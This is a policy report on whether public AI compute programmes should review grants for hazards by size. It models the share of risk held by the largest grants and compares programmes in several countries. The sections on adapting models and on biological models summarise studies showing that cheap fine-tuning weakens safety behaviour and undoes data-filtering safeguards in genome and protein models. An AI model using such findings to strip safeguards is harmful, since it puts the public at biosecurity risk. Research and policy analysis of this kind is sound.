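Abhijeet Kate, a consultant at digiCloud Solutions, estimated in an interview for Akshita Singh's *India's AI compute race* (2026) that training uses about 80% of GPU-hours. But by his estimates, more than 60% of the start-ups asking for access want GPUs for inference, about a quarter of demand is for fine-tuning, and only a small segment trains large models over long periods. These figures don't come from job records, but they fit the pattern in the subsidies. Reviewing only a programme's biggest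 users would cover most of the training but little of the fine-tuning.

Someone who wanted to make an existing model more dangerous would probably fine-tune it, and in India such a project could easily stay under the review threshold. Twenty-nine GPUs running continuously for a week use 4,872 GPU-hours, just within the limit for automatic approval.

Kate says that inference's share of requests is growing fast, which could spread the hours over more users, although a single popular chatbot can also use a lot of compute. Policy could have the opposite effect. Hari Balaji of the consultancy EY India told Akshita Singh that the country should concentrate its subsidised GPUs on "a few deserving players", because scale matters so much for the most advanced models. Reviewing the largest grants would then cover more of the compute. Omprakash Subbarao, who heads a research and development company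 at the Indian Institute of Science, preferred to give researchers in some fields a baseline amount with minimal friction, which would add to the small grants that receive only a light check.

### What totals and averages reveal elsewhere

Other public programmes have published less complete figures. The table draws on the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking's *AI Factories Update*, announcements by the Oak Ridge Leadership Computing Facility and NSF, the Digital Research Alliance of Canada's results for 2025, and the rules of the British call described earlier. EuroHPC, the American INCITE programme and the Canadian competition all serve general science as well as AI.

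| Programme | Number of projects | Compute | Information about sizes |
|---|---|---|---|
| EuroHPC, since 2021 | 2,334 | 145 million node-hours | average of 62,000 node-hours |
| INCITE, 2026 | 75 | 60% of the available time on the machines | ten awards, from 210,000 to 1.5 million node-hours |
| Canada, 2025 | 702 applications | 59% of processor capacity and 70% of GPU capacity | minimum request |
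| NAIRR pilot, US, since 2024 | over 800 | no total in the announcement | none in the announcement |
| AI Open Access, UK, 2026 | between 5 and 160 | up to 8 million GPU-hours | minimum and maximum request |

EuroHPC's average of 62,000 node-hours per project does not show how concentrated the grants are. If all 2,334 projects had received that amount, the largest 1% would hold 1% of the compute. If 2,311 projects had received 5,000 each and the other 23 had shared the rest of the same 145 million total, the largest 1% would hold 92%. The unit is also uncertain, because a node-hour on one of EuroHPC's roughly 15,600 nodes with ordinary processors is very different from a node-hour on one of its roughly 7,900 nodes with GPUs.

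EuroHPC has separate routes for projects of different sizes. Its AI routes for industry are called Playground, Fast Lane and Large Scale access, and those for conventional computing range from benchmark tests to "extreme scale". If EuroHPC published the number of projects and hours on each route, readers could draw a rough curve of how concentrated its computing time is.

INCITE is the Department of Energy's main programme for giving outside researchers time on its largest supercomputers. The 2026 awards are for time on Frontier, at Oak Ridge, and on Aurora and Polaris, at Argonne National Laboratory. Closely reviewing 75 projects would cover 60% of the available time on some of the most powerful public computers in the world.

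INCITE grants seem fairly equal in size. The largest of the ten awards that Oak Ridge highlights is seven times the smallest, whereas the median grant in XSEDE's top 1% was about 340 times XSEDE's overall median. The ten are not a random sample, and a node-hour on Polaris does not provide the same computing as one on Frontier. Still, INCITE accepts only projects that need a very large machine. The average request among the 143 proposals for 2026 was almost a million node-hours.

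In a programme like this, a size threshold would not help reviewers choose which projects to examine, so they would need to look at subjects instead. Three of the ten highlighted projects concern molecular biology: an AI system for designing new proteins from written prompts, a simulation of the protein on the surface of HIV, and AI models for finding drugs that act on RNA. Nothing in their descriptions suggests they are dangerous, but a biosecurity reviewer would probably read them first. Only one is among the three largest projects, and the protein-design project is the third smallest.

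The British call shows how a programme's rules can limit concentration. AI Open Access capped each project at 1.4 million hours, so no project could receive more than 17.5% of the total if all the hours were awarded. If five projects received the maximum, the remaining hours could fund up to 20 projects at the minimum, and the five would hold 87.5% of the total. A single call can look more equal than the programme it belongs to, because it leaves out the Gateway awards, which give each user thousands of hours. A fair comparison with XSEDE would rank projects from every route together.

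The National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR) gives American researchers and students access to computing and other tools for AI. NSF's announcement of a permanent NAIRR operations centre gives the number of projects the pilot has supported, but not how much compute they received. More than 25 private partners contribute to the pilot alongside public agencies. Ranking its projects would first require converting the different kinds of resource into a common unit, as ACCESS does with its credits.

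### Using Canadian machines without a grant

All these figures describe grants, but in Canada researchers can use a lot of public compute without one. The Digital Research Alliance of Canada holds a yearly competition, judged by experts, for large amounts of computing time. To enter, a project must ask for at least 200 core-years or 25 RGU-years. A core-year is one processor core for a year. An RGU, or reference GPU unit, weights each GPU model by its performance, so the Alliance can add up time on different machines. The minimum is partly meant to limit how many applications need review.

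Researchers who do not enter the competition can still run jobs. Anyone with an active account, including people a researcher sponsors, may use any of the systems when there is room, which the Alliance calls opportunistic use. These jobs have lower priority than those of award holders, so they may wait longer, and the Alliance guarantees no particular amount of computing time. Short jobs that need only a few cores usually start much sooner than large ones. A group that keeps jobs in the queue and can tolerate the wait may still get a lot done. According to the Alliance's records, many such groups use at least the competition's minimum amount of computing time.

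By the Alliance's cost estimates, 25 RGU-years are worth about C$29,000 and 200 core-years about C$22,000. A group can therefore use this much without an expert having read a proposal. It would be missing from a ranking of awards, even though it might actually use more computing than groups that went through the competition.

The capacity available for opportunistic use has grown quickly. The competition left 19% of GPU capacity unallocated in 2024 and 30% in 2025, after the Alliance had brought in new machines. The unallocated share of ordinary processor capacity rose from 19% to 41%. Total GPU capacity also roughly tripled, so unallocated GPU time increased fivefold, to about 5,800 RGU-years. That is enough for 232 groups at the minimum size, although some of it will have stood idle. The unallocated share also varies by machine. The competition allocated slightly more than all of Narval's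 GPU capacity but only 44% of Trillium's.

If the Alliance had reviewed every award in its 2025 competition for hazards, it would have covered at most 70% of the GPU capacity. Reviewing only the largest awards would have covered less. Applicants who failed the review might still have been able to use the machines. Under the current rules, a proposal that scores below 2.1 out of 5 receives no processor time, but the applicant can still use the systems opportunistically. This is sensible for merit review, since a weak project does little harm by using spare capacity. It would defeat the purpose of a hazard review, so a refusal on hazard grounds would have to apply to the applicant's account as well as the award.

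A size threshold in Canada would also have to be based on use. The Alliance already records each group's use, and could require a review when a group without an award passes 25 RGU-years in a year. By then the group would have done a large amount of computing, so a programme worried about smaller projects would need to check them earlier.

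## A statistical model of the risk held by the largest grants

Most public programmes publish only a few summary figures about grant sizes. A statistical distribution can fill in the gaps between those figures and be used to estimate what share of the risk the largest grants hold for any value of the risk exponent, β. The fits and percentages below are this report's own calculations except where another source is cited. They use XSEDE because its published figures are the most complete.

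### Lognormal and Pareto distributions

A quantity is lognormal if its logarithm follows the normal distribution, or bell curve. The size of a grant, s, is then

s = e^(μ + σz)

where z is a random draw from a standard bell curve, e^μ is the median grant, and σ is the spread. If σ is 2, a grant one standard deviation above the median is about 7 times the median, and a grant two standard deviations above it is about 55 times the median.

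In a Pareto distribution, also called a power law, the fraction of grants larger than s is

(s_min / s)^α

for every size above some minimum, s_min. Doubling the size always divides the number of larger grants by the same factor, 2^α. In a lognormal distribution that factor keeps growing, so extremely large grants are rarer. A smaller α means that the largest grants hold more of the total.

*Petascale Computational Systems* (Bell, Gray and Szalay, 2005) gives a reason to expect a lognormal distribution. It argues that the size of a scientific computation is the product of many independent factors, which for a weather simulation might include the number of grid points, time steps and repeat runs. The logarithm of the size is then a sum of many independent amounts, and such a sum tends towards a bell curve.

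Bell and his co-authors then concluded that the largest computations follow a power law. This does not strictly follow, although *Probability Distributions in Complex Systems* (2007) points out that a lognormal with a large spread can look like a power law over part of its range. The multiplying mechanism does not show which distribution applies, because researchers also use it to explain power laws, according to *Scale-dependent power law properties in hashtag usage time series of Weibo*. Grant sizes may also be distributed differently from computation sizes, because a grant's size depends on what an applicant requests and a programme agrees to.

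### Fitting the XSEDE grants

The mean of a lognormal distribution is e^(σ²/2) times its median. XSEDE's mean grant was 0.59 million core-hours and its median was 0.05 million, a ratio of 11.8, so σ is about 2.22. The largest fraction p of grants then holds Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) + σ) of the compute, where Φ(x) is the fraction of a standard bell curve that lies below x and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse, so Φ⁻¹(0.05) is −1.64.

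For a Pareto distribution, the corresponding share is p^(1 − 1/α). An α of 1.29 reproduces the share that XSEDE's top 1% actually held.

| Share of core-hours | Observed | Lognormal | Pareto matched to top 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1% of grants | 36% | 46% | 36% |
| Top 5% | 69% | 72% | 51% |
| Top 25% | 94% | 94% | 73% |
| Bottom 25% | 0.6% | 0.2% | 6% |

The lognormal matches the data well for a curve fitted only to the mean and the median. The Pareto curve is far too flat. Matching it to the top 5% instead puts too much of the compute, 57%, in the top 1%.

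Simakov and colleagues also published the median of each tier, which provides another check. About 1,760 grants were at least 0.64 million core-hours, 331 were at least 5.2 million, and 67 were at least 17.1 million. An eightfold increase in the size threshold reduced the number of grants above it by a factor of about five, and a further 3.3-fold increase reduced it by about five again. Under a power law, the 3.3-fold increase would have produced a smaller reduction than the eightfold one.

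This is an informal test. *Power-law distributions in empirical data* (Clauset, Shalizi and Newman, 2007) sets out a standard procedure that first checks whether a power law is plausible, then compares its likelihood with that of alternatives such as the lognormal. The procedure needs many data points. *Power-law distributions in binned empirical data* (2012) applied a version of this procedure to artificial data from a lognormal with a σ of 2.0, close to XSEDE's, and could rule out a power law only in samples of more than about 300. XSEDE's top 1% contains 133 grants, so a test on those alone would probably be inconclusive. The programme's public award records would allow a test on a much larger part of the distribution.

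The estimate of σ also depends on how much XSEDE chose to give in small grants. The overall median of 50,000 core-hours was also the median for Startup grants and for Campus Champions grants, which together made up about two-thirds of all grants. If XSEDE had doubled these grants, the overall median would have roughly doubled, but the total time granted would have grown by less than 8%. The same method would then have given a σ of about 1.9, even with the large grants unchanged. Among XRAC grants, which went to the review board, σ was about 1.6. A single smooth curve is therefore a convenient description of several overlapping groups of grants.

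### Limits on the largest grants

The lognormal's main error is in the top 1% of grants, where it puts 46% of the compute instead of 36%. It slightly underestimates the median grant in that tier (15 million core-hours instead of 17 million) but overestimates the mean (27 million instead of 21 million). The error must therefore come from the few dozen largest grants, which were smaller than the model predicts.

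The published variance gives a standard deviation of about 11 million core-hours for the 133 grants in the top 1%. With that spread, none of them can have been larger than about 150 million core-hours. But the lognormal predicts about two grants above that size, and a largest grant of well over 200 million.

One possible cause is that each machine has a fixed capacity. Trestles, a supercomputer in San Diego with 10,368 cores, could supply at most 91 million core-hours in a year. Only four of the machines in the data (Kraken, Stampede, Ranger and Comet) were big enough to supply 230 million in a year. But those four accounted for three-quarters of all the hours granted, and Stampede alone could supply nearly 900 million. On those machines, the need to share was a more likely limit. Stampede had more than 3,000 grants in four years, and a project that took a quarter of the machine would have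 displaced hundreds of others.

The largest projects may also have gone to Blue Waters, a separate NSF machine for work that needed a very large computer. Simakov and colleagues give its arrival as one reason big jobs became rarer on XSEDE. Stampede also limited a single job to 16,384 cores by default, 16% of the machine. NSF's computing as a whole was therefore probably more concentrated than XSEDE's records show.

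Grant sizes in a programme with an explicit maximum, such as the 1.4 million GPU-hours in Britain's AI Open Access call, would fit a lognormal distribution even less well. Observed figures for the top tier's share of compute, where they exist, are better than the model's estimates. The model is more useful for estimating the top tier's share of risk.

### From compute to expected harm

Suppose a grant's expected harm (the chance that the project causes harm multiplied by how bad the harm would be) is proportional to s^β. Under the lognormal, s^β equals e^(βμ) × e^(βσz). The first factor is the same for every grant, so it cancels out of any share of total expected harm, leaving a grant at position z on the bell curve with a weight of e^(βσz).

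The number of grants at each position is proportional to e^(−z²/2). Multiplying the two gives the total harm at that position, and the exponent can be rearranged:

βσz − z²/2 = −(z − βσ)²/2 + (βσ)²/2

The last term is again the same for every grant. What remains is a bell curve of the same width whose centre has moved from 0 to βσ. The top fraction p of grants begins at z = −Φ⁻¹(p), and the part of the shifted curve above that point is

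share of expected harm = Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) + βσ)

When β is 1, this is the formula for the share of compute. For the top 5% with a β of 0.5, the sum is −1.64 + 1.11 = −0.53, and 30% of a bell curve lies below −0.53. The formula doesn't depend on the median grant size, so it works equally well for grants measured in core-hours, GPU-hours or money.

The table uses XSEDE's σ of 2.22. Its last row shows how many of the 13,226 grants over five and a half years would have to be reviewed to cover half of the expected harm.

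| | β = 1 | β = 0.75 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.25 | β = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1% | 46% | 25% | 11% | 4% | 1% |
| Top 5% | 72% | 51% | 30% | 14% | 5% |
| Top 10% | 83% | 65% | 43% | 23% | 10% |
| Top 25% | 94% | 84% | 67% | 45% | 25% |
| Reviews to cover half | 170 | 630 | 1,800 | 3,800 | 6,600 |

The first column somewhat overstates the case for reviewing the top tier, because the largest real grants were smaller than the model's. The other columns are less affected, since a lower β gives those few grants less weight. A cruder calculation treats all grants within each band of the published data as equal in size and assumes nothing about the shape of the distribution. When β is 0.5, it puts 29% of the risk in the top 5% of grants, almost the same as the model's 30%.

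Halving β from 1 to 0.5 increases the number of reviews needed to cover half the harm about tenfold, from 170 to 1,800. A programme could easily have read 170 applications over five and a half years. Reading 1,800 would have meant more than 300 a year, though XSEDE's board did read proposals for more grants than that for scientific merit.

The largest grants' share of the expected harm depends more on β than on how concentrated the compute is. If India's 12 model builders, about 6% of its projects, held between 69% and 85% of the compute, σ is between 2.0 and 2.6. With a β of 0.5, those projects would hold between 30% and 40% of the expected harm. Better allocation records would narrow that range, but even perfect ones would not establish β, so a programme still would not know whether the true figure was 6% or 85%.

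β can also be negative. It combines how the damage from misuse grows with size and how the chance of misuse changes with size, and these may pull in opposite directions. If damage grew as the square root of size but the chance of misuse fell in proportion to s^0.75, β would be −0.25, and the top 5% would hold only 1.4% of the expected harm. The chance of misuse might fall in this way if people with bad intentions preferred small grants, and it could change if they reacted to the review itself.

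These percentages show how much of the total harm lies in the grants reviewed, and reviewers will miss some of it. If full review stopped half of that harm, reviewing the top 5% of grants would prevent 15% of the total when β is 0.5.

### Harms that need a minimum amount of compute

A smooth curve may describe some dangers poorly. Training a particular kind of model might require a minimum amount of compute, so that a smaller grant carries none of that risk on its own. If the review threshold is at or below this minimum, reviewing the top tier covers all of the harm, whatever β is.

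If the threshold is above the minimum, some dangerous grants escape review. Let q be the fraction of grants large enough to cause the harm. Reviewing the top fraction p, where p is smaller than q, then covers

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) + βσ) / Φ(Φ⁻¹(q) + βσ)

Suppose only the largest 10% of XSEDE grants were big enough to cause harm. A programme that reviewed the largest 5% would cover 87% of the harm if β were 1 for grants above the minimum size, 69% if β were 0.5, and 50% if extra compute made no difference. If the largest 25% of grants were big enough, the same programme would cover 76%, 44% and 20%, respectively.

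A minimum therefore strengthens the case for reviewing by size, but the threshold should be based on how much compute the harm requires rather than on a convenient percentage of grants. The minimum may also fall as methods improve. Suppose it starts at the boundary of the top 5%, about 1.9 million core-hours in the model, and then halves three times while the distribution of grants stays the same. About 24% of grants would then be large enough to cause the harm. If extra compute above the minimum made no difference, a programme that kept reviewing the top 5% would go from covering all of this harm to covering about a fifth of it.

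Real programmes face a mixture of dangers. If half of the expected harm required a grant in the top 5% and the other half were equally likely at any grant size, reviewing the top 5% would cover 52.5% of the total, almost the same as with a β of 0.75. But extending the review to the top 25% would raise the coverage to only 62.5%, compared with 84% for a β of 0.75. A programme that judged its risks by a single average exponent would therefore greatly overestimate the benefit of lowering its review threshold. It would do better to estimate the minimum grant size for each danger separately, and to use a different kind of check, such as one based on subject, for dangers with no minimum.

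The minimum also applies to the total compute someone can gather, which may be more than a single grant provides. Two projects that share an investigator, or one project that adds rented GPUs to its public allocation, could exceed the minimum even if each grant is below it.

### Cut-off sampling

National statistics offices face a similar choice when they survey businesses, since a few large firms account for most economic activity. Many leave out the smallest firms, a method called cut-off sampling. *A Framework for Cut-off Sampling in Business Survey Design* (Benedetti, Bee and Espa, 2010) describes a general version with three groups. The office surveys every firm in the "take-all" stratum, which contains the largest, surveys a random sample of those in the "take-some" stratum, and collects nothing from the "take-nothing" stratum. A programme that reviewed only its largest grants for hazards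 would have a take-all stratum and a take-nothing stratum, but no take-some stratum.

Cut-off sampling suits very unequal populations. *Cut-off Sampling and Estimation* (Elisson and Elvers, 2001) reports that in Swedish mining and manufacturing, firms with fewer than 10 employees made up 75% of firms but only about 5% of turnover. The split in XSEDE was almost identical, with the smallest 73% of grants holding 6% of the hours. Leaving out those 9,701 grants would make an estimate of the programme's total hours only 6% too low.

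Statisticians can do better by adding an estimate for the missing part. Let δ be the amount in the excluded group as a fraction of the amount in the included groups, and let δ̃ be the office's estimate of δ, usually from the last full census. Benedetti and his co-authors show that the bias in the total is

(δ̃ − δ) × (total of the included groups)

For the 9,701 small XSEDE grants, δ is 0.065. Even if the estimate for these grants were double the true value, the total would be only about 6% too large. *Letter to the Editor* (2011), a reply to Benedetti and colleagues, defends cut-off sampling because it "puts the unobserved data where it can cause the least harm". *Cut-Off Sampling in Federal Establishment Surveys*, by Yorgason, Lent and colleagues, reports that several American agencies also survey only the largest firms and use models to estimate the rest.

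The same formula shows why the method does not carry over to hazard review. Suppose a programme reviews the largest 5% of its grants and learns exactly how much harm they would cause. To get the total for all grants, it would have to multiply that amount by 1.4 if β is 1, by 3.4 if β is 0.5, and by 20 if β is 0. A statistics office can look up δ in a census, but there is no census of the harm that small compute grants cause. The programme would therefore have to assume how much harm the small grants add, which is what it wanted to find out.

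Extrapolating from large units to small ones can go wrong even when the quantity is easy to measure. Elisson and Elvers estimated the turnover of firms with 10 to 19 employees from the turnover per employee of firms with 20 to 49. Their estimate for metal products was 8% off, and a second model that used data from earlier years reduced the error to 2%. For leather, the two models were off by 45% and 42%. They concluded that a single cut-off would not suit every industry. Guadarrama, Molina and Tillé (2020), in *Small area estimation methods under cut-off sampling*, warn of severe bias if the excluded units differ from the sampled ones in what the survey measures. A biology project and a weather project with equal grants may differ in danger far more than leather and metal firms differ in turnover.

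The measure used for the cut-off can also be a poor guide to size. Some Swedish firms with no employees on paper had the turnover of a firm with 50 or even 500, in the most extreme cases because of recent reorganisations. A cut-off based on employees would have excluded them, so in their trial Elisson and Elvers put such firms in an extra group and included them all. A compute programme could likewise review every project that uses far more computing time than it was granted.

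Survey statisticians also sometimes choose their cut-off for administrative reasons. Benedetti and colleagues complain that statistical offices often exclude firms below a certain size because existing rules already divide firms that way, and that the offices largely ignore how this affects the results. A compute programme would make the same mistake if it reused its merit-review threshold without checking whether that threshold had anything to do with risk.

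### Monetary-unit sampling

Auditors who want to give large items more attention without ignoring small ones often use monetary-unit sampling, in which an item's chance of selection is proportional to its recorded value. As *Statistical Models and Analyses in Auditing* (National Academies Press) explains, the auditor keeps a running total of the items' values, picks dollars at equal intervals along it, and checks the items that contain those dollars. This method always selects items larger than the interval.

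EU law has a version of this method for checking how member states spend regional and social funds. Under *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2023/67* (2023), auditors who use it must check every unit of spending above the interval and select smaller ones in proportion to their value. A statistical sample must include at least 30 units, but it doesn't need more than 50 for programmes with reliable enough controls.

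Applied to XSEDE, an interval of 12 million core-hours would produce about 660 selections, roughly the number of grants in the top 5%. Reviewers would read every grant above 12 million core-hours. A median grant would have a 1 in 240 chance of being selected, and about 40 of the selections would fall on the 9,701 smallest grants. There would be fewer than 660 reviews, because some very large grants would be selected more than once. Reviewers would lose some coverage of grants between 2 and 12 million core-hours but gain a little information about smaller ones.

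The method is well justified in accounting because an item's value normally limits how wrong it can be. The original procedure assumes that errors are overstatements no larger than the recorded amount, so the error in a $100 invoice can be at most $100. But the cost of a compute grant, such as one for 5,000 GPU-hours, does not limit the damage that someone could do with a model trained on it.

Errors in real accounts do not grow in proportion to value either. Two studies summarised by National Academies Press examined accounts chosen because they contained many errors. Larger items were more likely to be wrong, but the average error did not appear to depend on an item's value. In the typical set of customer debts, 2.4% of items contained an error, and weighting the items by value raised this only to 4.0%. If expected error followed a power of value, these figures would suggest an exponent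 well below 1. These bookkeeping results cannot be used to estimate β for compute, but they show that problems need not be concentrated in large items even when the quantity itself heavily is.

Monetary-unit sampling still works in this situation because the auditor measures the error in each selected item. The auditor also knows each item's chance of selection, and can therefore scale the results up to the whole account without assuming that error grows with value. A hazard reviewer cannot measure a project's risk in this way. Reading an application gives the reviewer only an opinion about what the project might lead to, and later events may never confirm or refute it. A programme could use a sample to estimate how many of its grants reviewers would consider worrying. This estimate would be useful, but it would reflect any mistakes in the reviewers' judgement.

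Selecting by size can never pick items recorded as zero, so auditors have to examine them separately. The EU rules leave units with zero or negative values out of the main audit population. Canadian groups that use spare capacity without an award have a grant of zero, so selecting by grant size would never reach them.

### A random sample below the threshold

The US Census Bureau has modified cut-off sampling to avoid leaving out small units entirely. In its survey of local government employment, it used to divide the initial sample of towns and special districts by size, keep all the larger ones, and survey a random 56% of the smaller ones. Dumbacher and Hogue (2013), in *Optimal Cutoff Sampling for the Annual Survey of Public Employment and Payroll*, explain that this protects against bias from small governments that grow between censuses. They also looked for the best design with a smaller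 sample, and found that when Pennsylvania's sample shrank from 150 governments to 70, the best cut-off more than doubled and the sampling rate below it fell from 95% to 30%. Their method always kept at least 15 small governments, so it could not have shown whether dropping them all would be better.

For a compute programme, the equivalent is a random audit, meaning full review of grants picked by chance. Without one, a programme learns nothing from its reviews about the grants below the threshold. Australia's auditing standards board, the AUASB, defines audit sampling as a method in which every unit has a chance of selection, so that the auditor can draw conclusions about the whole population. Reviewing only the largest grants does not meet this definition, because the smaller ones have no chance of selection.

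Random audits are much better at measuring common problems than rare ones. Suppose 1 in 1,000 of the 12,564 XSEDE grants outside the top 5% had been dangerous, and reviewers could recognise every such case. A random audit of 100 of these grants would have had a 10% chance of finding at least one. If it found none, the programme could say with 95% confidence only that fewer than about 3% of the grants, or around 370, were dangerous. For a 95% chance of finding at least one, it would have had to audit nearly 3,000 grants, more than four times the number in the top 5%.

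A small random audit could more realistically measure things that happen often, such as the share of small projects that work on a sensitive subject, misdescribe their purpose or add users nobody has checked. Comparing those rates with those in the top tier would give a programme its own evidence about whether risk rises with size, even if it never found a dangerous project.

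## Experiments and recorded misuse involving small amounts of compute

Until programmes run audits of this kind, evidence on how harm varies with grant size has to come from experiments and recorded misuse. Experiments show how much compute different kinds of AI work take, and so what fits in a small grant. Recorded misuse shows what people have done with research computers. The experiments suggest that some worrying work needs so little compute that no threshold could separate it from ordinary research. But people can do such work without a public grant, which limits how much a programme can achieve by reviewing small grants closely.

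### Converting GPU-hours into operations

Developers and regulators usually measure the training of an AI model by the number of arithmetic operations it takes. To convert a grant into this unit, one multiplies its GPU-hours by 3,600 seconds and by the number of operations each GPU performs per second. Isambard-AI uses NVIDIA's GH200 chip, which has a peak speed of 990 trillion operations a second in the 16-bit arithmetic common in AI training, according to NVIDIA (2025). The company's datasheets also give a figure twice as high, but NVIDIA (2023) marks it as assuming sparsity, a shortcut that skips some of the multiplications and that most training does not use. GPUs spend part of their time waiting for data, so this calculation assumes 40% of the peak, or 3.96 × 10¹⁴ operations a second:

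- Gateway limit: 10,000 × 3,600 × 3.96 × 10¹⁴ ≈ 1.4 × 10²² operations
- AI Open Access maximum: 1,400,000 × 3,600 × 3.96 × 10¹⁴ ≈ 2.0 × 10²⁴ operations

The assumed 40% of peak is probably a little high. Two Swiss universities and the country's national supercomputing centre trained Apertus, an open family of language models, on Alps, a public machine with the same chip. The larger model has 70 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. *Apertus* (2025) reports that training it took 6.74 × 10²⁴ operations and about 6 million GPU-hours, which works out at 32% of the peak. At that rate, each UK grant would provide about a fifth fewer operations.

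The EU's AI Act provides two reference points. Its line for systemic risk is 10²⁵ operations, and a model that generates language, images or video normally counts as general-purpose above 10²³ operations, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ* in April 2026. The EU amended the Act in May 2026 to deal with implementation problems such as missing standards, according to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, since updated).

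The table compares the UK grants with these two lines and with two models, Apertus and EngGPT2. *EngGPT2* (2026) reports that training EngGPT2, an open language model, took 5.7 × 10²² operations. The last column shows how long each would take on GH200s running at 40% of their peak.

| | Operations | GPU-hours on a GH200 |
|---|---|---|
| Gateway limit | 1.4 × 10²² | 10,000 |
| EngGPT2 | 5.7 × 10²² | 40,000 |
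| AI Open Access minimum | 7.1 × 10²² | 50,000 |
| EU line for general-purpose models | 10²³ | 70,000 |
| AI Open Access maximum | 2.0 × 10²⁴ | 1.4 million |
| Apertus 70B | 6.7 × 10²⁴ | 4.7 million |
| EU line for systemic risk | 10²⁵ | 7.0 million |

A Gateway grant is well below the lower EU threshold, while most of the AI Open Access range lies between the two thresholds. The EU's rules are much looser for people who adapt an existing model. Under the Commission's guidelines, they take on a provider's duties only if the adaptation uses more than a third of the compute that went into the original. For Apertus 70B, a third is 2.2 × 10²⁴ operations, which is more than the largest UK grant provides, so a team could spend that entire grant adapting the model without taking on those duties.

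### Training a model from scratch

A common rule of thumb is that training takes about six operations per parameter for each token (a word or part of a word). A Gateway grant could therefore train a model with one billion parameters on about 2.4 trillion tokens, compared with the 15 trillion used to train Apertus. The resulting small model would be usable, but people can already download better ones.

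Mid-sized projects are close to the boundary between the two UK routes. The EngGPT2 team used about 250,000 GPU-hours on A100s, an older NVIDIA chip, at an estimated cost of €500,000. On GH200s, the same training would take 40,000 to 80,000 GPU-hours, depending on how efficiently the code ran. *Pretraining Finnish ModernBERTs* (2025) describes training a set of Finnish language models on 32 GPU modules of LUMI, a public supercomputer in Finland, for 1,257 hours, or about 40,000 module-hours. Because newer chips do more per hour, a review threshold fixed in GPU-hours lets larger models through each time a programme upgrades its hardware.

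A small grant can cover many separate experiments. *Mapping the Schedule x Bit-Width Boundary in Sub-100M Quantisation-Aware Training* (2026) used a EuroHPC grant on MareNostrum 5 in Barcelona to test ways of training very small models to work with less precise numbers. The study ran 1,345 experiments in about 2,020 GPU-hours, an average of 1.5 GPU-hours each. The topic is not dangerous, but a reviewer who approved a project like this would have authorised over a thousand training runs based on one description of their purpose.

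Very large grants have even more room for work that the application does not describe. *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) reports that the project to extend the Apertus models had an allocation of 9 million GPU-hours and that its logged training runs used about 2 million. The remaining hours were available for tests, data preparation and failed attempts, all of which a project like this needs. A side project the size of a full Gateway grant would have used about 0.1% of the allocation. Reviewing the application would cover the main model well but reveal little about what each of the project's many members might run.

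### Adapting an existing model

Adapting a finished model usually takes far less compute. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026) gives the GPU-hours that went into a family of open language models in two sizes. The team used H100s, which are the same generation of GPU as those in Isambard-AI's GH200s, so the hours are roughly comparable.

| Stage | 7 billion parameters | 32 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
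| Base model | 246,513 | 1,120,912 |
| Further training for step-by-step reasoning | 10,046 | 96,561 |
| Further training for following instructions | 4,169 | 7,128 |

The smaller model's reasoning stage took 4% as much compute as its base model and would almost exactly use up a Gateway grant. The larger model's reasoning stage would have required an AI Open Access grant. The base figures include a first round of training on reasoning examples, so turning a plain model into a reasoning model takes somewhat more compute than the second row shows. Still, a threshold of 50,000 GPU-hours would let most of the adaptation in this table go ahead with only a light check.

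Much useful research costs even less. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) compared two ways of fine-tuning models to recognise unsafe prompts. All its rented computing, including pilots and follow-up experiments, cost $88.60 for 109 GPU-hours on consumer graphics cards. *Lost in Refusal* (2026) examined how harmless fine-tuning in several languages affects a model's safety, and how far automatic judges can be trusted to measure the change. The 45 fine-tuning runs in its main experiment took 44 hours in total on one Apple laptop. Another 26 GPU-hours in the cloud cost $39.60. Together, the two studies used less than 2% of the hours in a Gateway grant, on much slower hardware.

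Both were safety research, but they show what other people could afford to do. They also raise the possibility of accidents. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) found that fine-tuning an open model on ordinary data can make it more likely to give harmful answers, even if nobody intends this. *Lost in Refusal* recommends that developers repeat their safety tests after a harmless fine-tune, in every language the model will serve. A programme could ask about these tests on the form for its smallest grants. An honest team that had not thought of them might then run them, and an official could check the answer very quickly.

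The same 2025 study fine-tuned a closed model, GPT-4o-mini, through OpenAI's service. The two runs cost $17.42 and $37.95, and the model became less harmful. OpenAI's log showed a safety evaluation after training, which the study cites as a sign that the company had built safeguards into the service. A user with a compute grant gets bare GPUs and can run an open model on them, so no company tests the result, and a programme that wants such a test has to require one.

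### Biological models

Some developers of biological models leave data about dangerous viruses out of training to make the models less useful for harmful work. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) tested whether this precaution withstands fine-tuning in an open genome model with 7 billion parameters. After 0.72 GPU-hours of fine-tuning on an H100, the model predicted sequences of a kind it had not seen about as well as it predicted harmless ones. A Gateway grant provides enough compute to do this nearly 14,000 times.

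*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) found a similar weakness in protein models with between 8 million and 650 million parameters. With further training, the filtered models caught up with unfiltered models of the same size, both in predicting sequences and in matching the results of laboratory experiments. Recovery was quick at every size. To catch up in predicting sequences, the smallest models needed up to 500 training steps and the largest up to 2,000.

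These results show how little compute the work required, but they do not show that anyone could make a pathogen this way. A model that predicts sequences well may still be of little help in designing a working virus, and producing one requires laboratory skills and materials that no compute grant provides. The experiments used too little compute for a grant-size threshold to catch this kind of work. Even India's limit of 5,000 GPU-hours for automatic approval is almost 7,000 times too high.

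These cases also give a reason not to put much effort into catching misuse through small grants. Renting an H100 for 0.72 hours costs a few euros, so a person with bad intentions has no reason to fill in a form, give a work email address and wait a month for access. Refusing that person a grant would prevent almost nothing. Small grants matter more for work that needs thousands of GPU-hours, such as training a 7-billion-parameter model to reason. At the €2 per GPU-hour that the EngGPT2 team assumed, a full Gateway grant is worth about €20,000, which many individuals could not easily pay. Close review of small grants would therefore do the most good near the top of the Gateway range, if any dangerous work needs that much compute.

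### Running open models as agents

An AI agent is a model that works through a task in many steps, for example by writing programs, running them and correcting its mistakes. The compute it needs depends on the size of the model and how long it works. A model with 32 billion parameters takes up 64 gigabytes at 16-bit precision, so it fits on a single GH200, which has at least 96 gigabytes of memory. A Gateway grant could therefore keep four or five copies running continuously for three months, and each copy can usually serve several agents at once. A 70-billion-parameter model needs two GPUs, so the grant would support about two copies.

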